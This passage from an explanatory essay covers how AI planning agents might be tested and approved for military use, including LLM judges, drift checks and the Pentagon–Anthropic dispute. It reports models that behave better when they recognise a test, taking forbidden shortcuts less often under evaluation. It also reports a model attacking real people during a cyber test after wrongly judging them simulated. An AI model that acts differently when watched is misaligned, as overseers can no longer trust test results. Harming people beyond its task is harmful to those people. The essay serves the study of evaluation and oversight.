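- Known variation: given the same task and the same starting memory, it proposes a rectangle with more than 20 civilian vehicles in under 1 per cent of runs.

About 300 simulated runs without such a proposal would support the last claim, but only for that task and that memory. The idea of a bounded mission comes from driverless cars, but it is harder to apply in war because an enemy tries to push the agent outside the bounds. Enforced limits have the same weakness as runtime assurance on the munition, because a simple program can measure the distance to a road but cannot check whether the agent has understood the commander.

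Checking every step by hand is slow, so testers may use another language model as a judge. Studies cited by Richard and colleagues found that a judge's verdicts can change when testers reword the instructions without altering their meaning. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to explore and sort records, but not to certify a system.

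An army could freeze a copy of an agent, including its memory, when officials approve it. To check whether the agent has changed in service, the army would give both versions a sample of the same live inputs. If their proposals differed by more than the normal variation between runs, the memory accumulated since approval would be a likely cause. The comparison would not show which version was better.

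Richard and colleagues would manage the remaining uncertainty by treating approval as a continuing decision. Evidence would have an expiry condition, and a named person or office would own each remaining risk. Approval of the planning agent might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as somebody connected a new tool, unless its owner renewed it on fresh evidence. This is firmer than the directive, which does not name anyone who must withdraw a weapon. But the paper sets no threshold for how large a change in behaviour should lead to a retest, a return to an earlier version or retirement.

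### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. The example munition's model gives the same picture the same score on a test range and in battle. A language model also processes the context, and a tidy scenario or an invented place name can reveal that a mission is a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that signals inside one model distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts.

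The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many properties that help people oversee agents are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

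A model that considers this possibility may still behave normally. The evidence weakens if its behaviour changes. Suppose the planning agent proposes a dangerous rectangle in 1 per cent of missions that it treats as tests and in 10 per cent of all others. If it treats 96 per cent of test missions as tests, testers will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

In war, the rate could be close to 10 per cent. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, as more runs of a biased simulator would.

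There is some evidence that language models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it did not involve weapons. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The company gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour.

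Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were simulated. A military agent that treated a real village as part of an exercise could do far more harm than one that was too cautious in a test.

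Testers can run the same missions with and without clues that they are tests, and measure how the agent's behavior differs. They can also use shadow testing, which gives the agent real inputs without acting on its proposals, but an agent with a memory might detect that they never lead to a launch.

### Who should judge whether a model is reliable enough?

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how the military could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon already used them for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic barred their use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, through both its contract and safeguards in the models. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. It threatened to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply chain risk unless the company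 agreed by 27 February, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow the company's models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. A developer is well placed to judge reliability because it knows how it trained the model and which faults it has found. Developers also normally gain by overstating what their products can do, so a developer's warning against a use deserves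 attention. The Pentagon's test manual does not yet cover such models.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement. He argued that the company's restrictions could jeopardise "critical military operations", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* reports that an official told Axios that negotiating individual uses was impractical. The blog post *PENTAGON-ANTHROPIC CLASH REACHES INFLECTION POINT* (2026) reproduces a Breaking Defense headline in which the Pentagon's technology chief calls it "not democratic" for the company to limit military use. On this view, officials who answer to an elected government should decide which weapons are good enough, because they are responsible for the consequences of fielding a weapon or going without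 it. The military also knows the missions and the enemy, and can run secret trials that a supplier cannot.

In these public statements, neither side gave a failure rate or said what rate would be acceptable, so outsiders cannot check the claim about reliability. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, but only the military can test it with ordinary crews against a realistic enemy. A sensible rule would require the developer to disclose known faults, have independent testers run the trials, and leave approval to officials. The developer could still decline to sell. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier.

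That arrangement would leave open how to handle safeguards inside a model. If the planning agent refused a lawful request during a mission, a commander would count that as a failure. Testers would therefore have to use the exact version the army meant to field, with its safeguards in place, and record refusals as well as dangerous proposals.
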